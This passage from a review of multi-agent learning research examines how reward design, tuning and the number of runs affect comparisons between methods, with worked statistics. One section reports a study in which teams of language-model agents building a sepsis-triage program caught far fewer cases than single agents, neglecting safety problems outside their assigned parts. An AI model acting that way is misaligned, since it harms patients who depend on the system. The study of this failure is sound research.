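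The software release is the closest test of the objective itself. Paliskara and colleagues kept the four agents and their users but gave the agents a charter with instructions to treat their four changes as one release and agree on an order early. The charter raised the average score by about 3 points with Opus 5 and 2 with Sonnet 5, while the gaps to the coordinator were 11 and 15. The gain was clear only for Opus 5 in the hardest scenario, where its score rose from 65% to 81%.

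This is a weak test of a shared objective, because even the agents without the charter had instructions to get the most valuable set of changes into the release. They seem to have lacked a common view of which changes were most valuable. When they instead received the release manager's order of priority, the average rose to 96% with Opus 5 and 83% with Sonnet 5, though these figures come from only five runs per scenario.

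### A shared goal that no agent owns

Teams can also do worse when every agent has the same goal. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) gave each task to either one agent or a team of a project manager and eight programmers, all running the same model. One task was to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases at an average cost of at most $1,000 per patient.

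The agents could not meet both the safety goal and the cost goal. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27 to meet the safety goal. Treatment costs $4,000 and discharge $500, which makes the average cost at least $1,445 per patient.

The share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams running Anthropic's Mythos Preview than for a single agent. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 or less for the remaining two. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other models' gaps were between 12 and 17. These are gaps in safety, not in total performance, because a program that treats fewer patients also costs less. Srinivasan and colleagues use the single agent's choice as the standard because, they argue, it shows what the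 model does when fully informed.

They attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, a term from research on bystanders, who are less likely to help when others are present. A language model read the transcripts and recorded whether any agent had done each of three things: tested the complete program, noticed harm to patients, and tried to fix it. Teams did each of these less often. Across the five models, a single agent scored 24 points higher on safety than a team, but among runs that were alike in these three behaviours, the estimated difference was only 4 points. This is a correlation, and it was much weaker in the news task, where the behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model.

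In an experiment that supports the explanation more directly, making one programmer responsible for the whole system's safety, with authority to change any file, raised the sepsis score by an estimated 26 points. Adding a written safety specification brought the gain to 32 points. Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help.

Diffusion of responsibility resembles the lazy agent problem in that an agent does less for a shared outcome than it would do alone. But lazy agents learn this behavior from a shared reward, whereas Srinivasan and colleagues did not train their agents or reward them during the task. Their agents did complete the parts assigned to them, but neglected problems outside those parts.

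Better credit assignment can help a lazy agent, but not one that has stopped learning and treats a problem as another agent's job. Training might still prevent that habit from forming. In Zarov and colleagues' organisations, the share of runs in which one agent reviewed another's work rose from 40% to 67% under collective reward, although these reviews were aimed at improving the task score rather than safety.

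### Language-model agents among strangers

The agents discussed so far worked with copies of the same model and the same surrounding software. In *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*, Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues (2025) report on a 2024 contest that tested agents with partners from other developers, following the design of Melting Pot. Agents described their actions in ordinary language, and a language model acting as game master decided what happened.

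The five settings included haggling over fruit, deciding whether to join a strike, and negotiating an alliance between two villages. All 25 entries ran on Gemma 2, a small model with 9 billion parameters. Contestants wrote only the code around it, which supplied the model's memory, instructions and reasoning steps. They did not know the test scenarios in advance.

The average score was 0.426, on a scale from 0 (the worst possible score in each scenario) to 1 (the best). Only five entries did significantly better than a simple baseline called the rational agent. Scores were lower in scenarios that called for persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions or discouraging antisocial behaviour, with each requirement reducing the expected score by 10 to 20 percentage points. The transcripts also showed agents losing track of their goals, making selfish decisions and departing from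 their intended strategies.

Rankings depended heavily on the partners. When the five finalists and the baseline played one another, the entry rated highest in the main evaluation came last by the same rating and fourth by three other ranking methods. The eventual winner had been fourth in the main evaluation.

Smith and colleagues caution that some of the failures came from Gemma 2 producing meaningless output, and that contestants may have fitted their agents too closely to the practice scenarios. The average score is weak evidence of what the much stronger models of 2026 would do. The changes in ranking are more likely to carry over to those models, since agents trained by reinforcement learning showed the same dependence on partners.

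### Which comparisons isolate the objective

| Comparison | Model | Objective | Other differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zarov and colleagues, organisation and single agent | Same | Same | Number of agents |
| Zarov and colleagues, Avalon-M1-Mini and Nemotron 3 Super | Different | Different in training | Training tasks and data |
| Paliskara and colleagues, coordinator and team | Same | Different | Information, number of agents |
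| Paliskara and colleagues, team with and without charter | Same | Partly different | Advice on setting priorities |
| Srinivasan and colleagues, team and single agent | Same | Same | Number of agents, division of work |
| Smith and colleagues, contest entries | Same | Each agent's own score | Surrounding code, partners |

Only Paliskara and colleagues change the objective while keeping the model fixed, and their charter comes closest to changing the objective alone. The comparison between Avalon-M1-Mini and Nemotron 3 Super changes both the model and the objective. NVIDIA trained Nemotron 3 Super from the same base as Avalon-M1-Mini, but without the collective reward and on different tasks. Avalon-M1-Mini scored higher on every benchmark when each model used its better configuration, but it also scored higher on nearly all of them as a single agent, so the lead can't be credited to the collective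 reward. None of the four papers trains the same language-model agents on the same tasks with individual reward and then with collective reward, as Guo and colleagues did for IPPO.

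## What a fair comparison has to hold equal

Guo and colleagues could attribute the gain from collective reward to the reward itself because they used IPPO throughout. Even with the algorithm held fixed, though, one side of a comparison may get more tuning or more information during training, and the gap between two averages may be no larger than the variation between runs. Most of the evidence on how often these problems occur comes from fully cooperative games, where every method learns from the same reward and a fair comparison should be easy.

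### How cooperative studies report their results

Gorsane, Mahjoub and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a Standardised Performance Evaluation Protocol for Cooperative MARL*, examined 75 papers on cooperative multi-agent learning from 2016 to 2022. A third gave no measure of uncertainty, and most used only a few training runs per algorithm. Many did not report how often agents were evaluated or over how many test runs. About 40% of the papers from 2021 had no ablation study, an experiment that removes one part of a method to measure how much it contributes.

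QMIX was the most popular algorithm in these papers, and its scores on the same StarCraft tasks differed widely from one paper to the next. On one task, the version of the game and the length of training explained some of the variation. But scores still differed between papers that matched on both and on every other detail they reported. Copying a baseline's score from an earlier paper is therefore risky, even if the game has the same name and version.

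The choice of tasks can also decide a ranking. Gorsane and colleagues reanalysed results from the original StarCraft benchmark, which had five runs of each algorithm on 14 maps. Across all 14, QMIX beat VDN. On just two easy, two medium and two hard maps, a common selection in the literature, the two algorithms did equally well and VDN needed less training. They chose these six maps to make the point, but an author who picks maps after seeing the results could unintentionally change a ranking in the same way.

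Papadopoulos, Kontogiannis and colleagues (2025), in *An Extended Benchmarking of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, tested 11 algorithms on fully cooperative tasks such as cooking, warehouse delivery and pushing boxes. Researchers had evaluated most of these algorithms on StarCraft or a football game, where the team plays against scripted opponents. Many algorithms that lead on those two benchmarks did worse than standard ones on the fully cooperative tasks. Papadopoulos and colleagues also report training times, because an algorithm that learns more from each step may take longer to compute each step.

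Tuning can change a ranking even when the tasks stay the same. Many researchers had considered PPO a poor choice for teams because it discards its data after each update. Yu and colleagues showed in 2021 that PPO with well-chosen settings matched or beat specialised cooperative methods on most of their tasks. The settings that mattered were ordinary, such as how to scale the value estimates and how often to reuse a batch of data. PPO's poor reputation had therefore come partly from how people configured it. A QMIX baseline in a social dilemma could also look worse than it is because of poor tuning, since researchers have much more incentive to tune their own method than its rivals.

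### How many runs a difference needs

Comparisons of methods for mixed-motive games also rest on few runs. Li and colleagues trained AgA three times, Kim and Sycara trained FCGrad four times, Kong and colleagues trained LASE five times, and Yang and colleagues tested learned incentives in Clean Up with five runs. Whether these are enough runs depends on the size of the gap between methods and how much the results vary from run to run.

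The Clean Up results from the reward-exchange sweep can serve as an example. IPPO earned 970 on collective reward, with a standard deviation of 90, and 1,310 at a ratio of 0.75, with a standard deviation of 410. Guo and colleagues do not state how many runs these figures come from. Suppose there were five for each setting. Welch's t-test, which allows the two groups to vary by different amounts, divides the gap by its standard error:

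t = (1310 − 970) / √(410²/5 + 90²/5) = 340 / 188 ≈ 1.8

With so few runs, t would have to exceed about 2.7 to be significant at the 5% level. The result is inconclusive. The table gives the same calculation for all three intermediate ratios:

| Ratio | Mean return | Standard deviation | Gap to collective reward | t | 95% interval for the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1,260 | 87 | 290 | 5.2 | 160 to 420 |
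| 0.5 | 1,780 | 340 | 810 | 5.1 | 390 to 1,230 |
| 0.75 | 1,310 | 410 | 340 | 1.8 | −160 to 840 |

The gap at a ratio of 0.25 is smaller than the gap at 0.75, but the evidence for it is much stronger because the runs at 0.25 varied far less. With three runs per setting instead of five, even the gap of 810 would barely reach significance. If the true gap at 0.75 is 340 and the standard deviations stay the same, researchers would need about 14 runs of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

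These calculations assume that runs scatter around one typical value, which may be wrong. Pant and Yu first trained each of their algorithms seven times. When they added more runs in a game about a software platform and its developers, the average returns of four algorithms fell by 59% to 93%. For two of these, MADDPG and its variant MATD3, a statistical test confirmed that the returns formed two clusters, one around 3,000 and the other above 40,000. An average across both clusters isn't typical of any run, and seven runs can easily come mostly from one cluster.

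Gorsane and colleagues recommend the interquartile mean, which drops the highest and lowest quarters of the results before averaging, so that a few lucky runs don't inflate the average. In a social dilemma, however, the lowest quarter may contain the runs in which cooperation collapsed, so readers also need the individual results. They also recommend their tools for games with a single return to track. In a mixed-motive game, each agent has its own return, so a comparison needs a fairness measure alongside the total.

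### Equal tuning

Guo and colleagues tuned some methods more thoroughly than others. They tuned the penalty for social value orientation and plotted reward exchange at its best ratio. Their settings for IPPO on collective reward have a tuning switch turned on, but they describe no search. MAPPO ran with twice IPPO's learning rate and used 400 steps of experience per update, compared with 256,000 for IPPO. The collective-reward baselines might do better with a documented search of their own.

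Picking the best of several settings also inflates a score. Suppose an author tries ten equally good settings and reports the one with the highest average. That average will be about 1.5 standard errors too high by luck. With five runs and a standard deviation of 340, that is about 230 points in Clean Up. Picking the best of three ratios adds about 130 points under the same assumptions, which is too little to explain the 810-point gap between a ratio of 0.5 and collective reward.

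Researchers can avoid this bias by choosing settings on one set of random seeds and reporting results on another. Mohamed and colleagues tuned their agents on three seeds and tested them on eight new ones. In Commons Harvest, one of their methods did much worse on the new seeds than agents with no social preference, averaging −1,604, even though it used the setting that had seemed best during tuning.

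It is less clear what equal tuning should mean. Mohamed and colleagues gave all agents the same PPO settings in their main Clean Up and Commons Harvest runs. This is simple, but they had chosen the Commons Harvest settings by testing plain PPO, so those settings may suit plain PPO best. Pant and Yu instead used default settings from the original papers where they could and did not tune them for individual games.

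Using default settings treats every algorithm alike but can leave some badly configured. In at least three of Pant and Yu's four classes of games, IPPO scored below agents that picked a random level of cooperation. IPPO may have learned to be selfish, while random agents cooperate about half the time, or its settings may have been poor. A small search over settings can help separate such explanations. When IPPO agents in an extended version of one game kept settling on the same extreme action, Pant and Yu retrained them with four levels of encouragement to explore, up to 20 times the default. Most runs still ended at that action, so too little encouragement to explore was not the cause.

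A fairer rule gives every arm of the experiment the same search budget, with equal numbers of settings and of runs per setting. The collective-reward baseline then gets its own search, which it needs because summing rewards changes their scale. Scale can matter a great deal. In a control run by Mohamed and colleagues, agents that only rescaled their own reward and used no information about the others earned 302 in Commons Harvest, compared with 211 for plain PPO.

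The search also needs to use the same selection criterion for every algorithm. Mohamed and colleagues selected settings once by collective return and once by a version of the geometric mean, which rewards equal shares. Across all the settings they tried in Clean Up, agents with access to the others' true rewards did best by collective return, while agents that had to estimate those rewards did best by the geometric mean. A researcher who reported only one of these results could have concluded that either approach was better, depending on the criterion.

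### What agents learn about one another in training

Training reward and training information are separate factors, but comparisons often change both. An agent may have access to:

- **Its own reward**, the minimum for any learner.
- **The others' rewards**, either separately or only as a total, as under collective reward.
- **The others' observations and actions**, which MAPPO's value estimate can use even if each agent trains on its own reward.
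- **The others' learning rules**. In Yang and colleagues' method, for example, an agent that pays another estimates how the payment will change what the recipient learns.

Agents with the same owner may be able to share information about their rewards freely. But if the agents belong to competing companies, a method that needs every agent's rewards may be unusable, even if it scores well.

The study by Mohamed and colleagues, from October 2026, measures what access to the others' rewards is worth. Some of their agents with social preferences received the others' true rewards, while the rest had to estimate them with a model of their own reward. The table compares two preferences, one in which an agent benefits when the others do well and one based on social value orientation. In both cases the researchers added the preference to the agent's reward. The values are collective returns with 95%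 confidence intervals over eight runs:

| Preference | Clean Up, true rewards | Clean Up, estimates | Commons Harvest, true rewards | Commons Harvest, estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit from others' success | 1,530 ± 289 | 1,512 ± 140 | 657 ± 86 | −1,604 ± 4,721 |
| Social value orientation | 1,405 ± 316 | 1,357 ± 192 | 744 ± 128 | 280 ± 35 |

Plain PPO earned 248 in Clean Up and 211 in Commons Harvest. Agents that estimated rewards therefore kept nearly all of the gain from a social preference in Clean Up, but in Commons Harvest they lost most of it or did worse than plain PPO. Mohamed and colleagues attribute the loss to poor estimates. The model had to recognise rewards from image features that the agents had learned for another purpose, and a penalty of 50 for being hit by a beam dominated what it learned. A better way of estimating rewards might therefore reduce the loss.

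The comparison of inequity-averse agents with hidden and visible rewards can't show that hiding rewards helps, because it changes two things at once. In Clean Up, agents that estimated the hidden rewards earned 1,353, and agents that saw the true rewards earned 964. But only the agents with estimates used a look-ahead, which credits a cleaner with the apples it can expect to eat soon. The look-ahead roughly doubled their return, so without it they would probably have earned less than the agents with true rewards.

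In these experiments, an apple was worth the same to every agent, so each agent's own experience was a good guide to the others' rewards. Mohamed and colleagues also tested a version of Clean Up in which two of the five agents valued apples twice as much. Agents that knew the others' true rewards and agents that estimated them still earned similar totals. The researchers never hid the others' observations and actions, so the results do not measure how much that information helps.

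### Separating the score from the training reward

A comparison of methods trained on different rewards needs a score that is defined independently of those rewards. Bahrpeyma, Heik and Reichelt (2026) apply this principle in *AssemblyGrid v1*, a benchmark in which a grid of robots assembles products, passing parts to their neighbours and forming temporary groups for operations that one robot cannot do alone. The measures of success describe production and do not depend on the reward or the type of controller, so they could evaluate IPPO, MAPPO and QMIX on the same task as hand-designed controllers that do not learn from a reward. The task is fully cooperative, however, so it can't test how a method handles conflicting interests.

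Coopetition-Gym, Pant and Yu's benchmark that separates payoffs from training rewards, covers mixed-motive games. Its integrated reward adds a weighted share of the other agents' payoffs to an agent's own. The leading type of algorithm changed between private and integrated reward in 11 of the 20 games. In a game modelled on Apple's App Store, the best independent learner was 8.1% ahead of the best centrally trained algorithm on private reward, but 1.7% behind on integrated reward and 3.5% behind on cooperative reward. The 1.7% gap may be noise, since the gap on integrated reward across all five games of that class was not statistically significant.

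Pant and Yu may also have changed the score when they changed the reward. They estimate how much of an agent's return comes from the others' payoffs by comparing its returns under integrated and private reward. In one class of games, this share grew with the number of agents n roughly as 1 − 1/n. If all agents earn the same and the integrated reward counts every agent's payoff fully, the share is 1 − 1/n even if no agent changes its behaviour. The match suggests that Pant and Yu measured returns in the reward the agents trained on. Scoring every run by the game's payoffs would show whether changing the reward also changed which algorithm produced the highest payoffs.

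### A design that crosses the factors

An experiment that meets these requirements has four factors: the algorithm, the training reward, the training information and the partners in the test. Researchers would train each algorithm on several rewards with the same search budget and score all runs the same way. Some combinations are impossible, because QMIX cannot train on separate rewards and no agent can train on collective reward without learning something about the other agents' rewards.

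Each row of the table describes one comparison within this design:

| Comparison | What stays the same | What the gap measures | Who has done it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain learner on individual and on collective reward | Algorithm | Effect of the reward | Guo and colleagues |
| Team algorithm and plain learner, both on collective reward | Reward | What the team algorithm adds | Guo and colleagues, with unequal settings |
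| New method's algorithm on its usual signal and on collective reward | Algorithm | Effect of the new training signal | Wei and colleagues. A proposal for most other methods |
| New method and plain learner on partially shared reward | Game and score | Whether simple sharing does as well | Li and colleagues, in one form. A proposal for most other methods |
| Learner with others' true rewards and with estimates | Algorithm and preference | Worth of access to others' rewards | Mohamed and colleagues |
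| Learner on its own reward, with and without joint observations | Algorithm and reward | Worth of joint observations | Proposal for these games |
| Further training on individual and on collective reward, after collective training | Algorithm and starting policies | Whether cooperation survives self-interest | Proposal |
| Trained agents with familiar and with unfamiliar partners | Policies | Dependence on familiar partners | The Melting Pot studies, with background populations |

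The most useful addition to a typical paper is a run that trains the new method's algorithm on collective reward. If Morri and colleagues also trained their actor-critic method on the summed rewards they gave QMIX, that version's lead over QMIX would measure the difference between the algorithms, and the gap between the two actor-critic versions would measure the effect of the reward. The added run must use the same algorithm and the same definition of the collective objective, unlike the AgA comparison in Clean Up, where the objectives differed.

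In games like Clean Up, a plain learner such as IPPO is a stronger baseline when trained on partially shared reward than on full collective reward. Many new methods change how much an agent gains from the others' success, sometimes through complicated mechanisms. If IPPO with a fixed share of the others' rewards matches such a method's total return, the added complexity doesn't improve return, though the method may still be worth using because it needs less information or divides the reward more fairly.

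Further training on individual reward tests whether agents keep cooperating once they can gain by defecting. Researchers would make two copies of policies trained on collective reward, then train one on individual reward and the other on collective reward for the same number of steps. The copy kept on collective reward controls for the effect of longer training. Both copies need the same learning rate and amount of exploration. Guo and colleagues lowered IPPO's learning rate during training. If the rate is already very low when the further training starts, agents would keep cooperating whatever their reward, because they barely learn any more.

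In a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma or a Stag Hunt, the payoffs make it easy to predict whether agents that already know how to cooperate will keep doing so. It is not easy to predict in Clean Up, where agents may keep cleaning the river because they need the apples, or each may stop and leave the cleaning to the others. Either result would help to distinguish a failure to discover cleaning from a reason not to clean.

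The effect of the reward has to be measured separately for each algorithm, even though this takes more runs, because it can differ between algorithms. In a game modelled on the Apache open-source project, Pant and Yu trained MADDPG and two related algorithms 13 times each on each of three rewards. All 78 runs on integrated or cooperative reward broke down numerically and produced no usable score, while 35 of the 39 runs on private reward finished normally. Other algorithms, including MASAC, worked on all three rewards.

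The effect of the reward also depended on the training schedule. In a follow-up with 135 shorter runs where learning started earlier, the same three algorithms broke down on every reward, including private reward. A researcher who tested only one reward or one schedule would have drawn the wrong conclusion about when these algorithms work.

### An invented method that scores 1,200

Suppose a paper presents a method for seven-player Clean Up in which each agent learns from its own reward plus a bonus based only on what it observes. Over five runs, it earns 1,200 on average with a standard deviation of 100. The authors rerun IPPO under the same rules and search budget and get the same figures as Guo and colleagues: 0 on individual reward, 970 on collective reward and 1,780 at a sharing ratio of 0.5. The paper could make several claims:

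| Claim | Does it survive? |
|---|---|
| The method earns more than IPPO on individual reward | Yes, 1,200 against 0 |
| The method earns more than IPPO on collective reward | Yes, the gap is 230 and t is about 3.8 |
| Agents can cooperate here without access to others' rewards | Yes, if the bonus really does not use them |
| The method comes close to the most the group can earn | No, IPPO has earned 1,780 |
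| The method beats simple reward sharing | No |
| The method's learning algorithm is better than IPPO | Unknown, because the training signal also changed |

The claim about collective reward depends on how much the method's runs vary. If their standard deviation were 400 instead of 100, the t-statistic would fall to about 1.3 and the comparison would be inconclusive. Even with the smallest amount of sharing in the sweep, a ratio of 0.25, IPPO earned 1,260, which can't be reliably distinguished from 1,200 with five runs.

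The score of 0 may mean that the agents never discovered cleaning. If so, a bonus that merely encourages agents to try new actions could beat it without changing any incentives. One could test this by first teaching the IPPO agents to clean, as Willis and colleagues did, and then comparing the two methods again.

Training the learning algorithm on collective reward would settle the claim about it. If it earned 1,500, it would be better than IPPO at learning from the same team reward, and using private information instead would reduce the group's reward by about 300. If it earned 950, it would have no clear advantage over IPPO on that reward, and its lead of 230 in the original comparison would come from the bonus.

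None of these results would show how the agents treat others they didn't train with. That would require testing the finished policies with agents from other training runs, including some that never clean.

### What the full design costs

Even a modest version requires many runs. Two algorithms, three rewards, and training with and without joint observations make 12 combinations. With 14 runs of each, that is 168 runs. At 300 million steps per run, which Guo and colleagues used for Clean Up, the total is about 50 billion steps.

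Their simulator runs Clean Up at about 610,000 steps per second on one GPU when agents act at random. At that speed, the simulation would take about 23 hours, plus the time to train the networks. A single copy of the original Melting Pot version runs at 2,700 steps per second and would take about seven months, although researchers can run many copies in parallel.

Tuning takes more compute than the final runs. Trying 20 settings three times each for all 12 combinations adds 720 runs. Tests with unfamiliar partners take little compute by comparison, because the trained agents no longer learn, but someone has to train or write the partners first.

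Pant and Yu spent $10,500 on a study with 25,708 training runs, or about 40 cents per run. Each action in their games is a single number, and an episode lasts at most 200 steps, so the same budget would buy far fewer runs in a more complex game like Clean Up.

A team with a smaller budget could begin with the two arms most likely to overturn its main claim, which are its own algorithm on collective reward and a plain learner on partially shared reward. At 14 runs each, these add 28 runs plus tuning. For the invented method, they would show whether the algorithm or the bonus was responsible for the lead over collective reward, and that simple sharing earns more than either.
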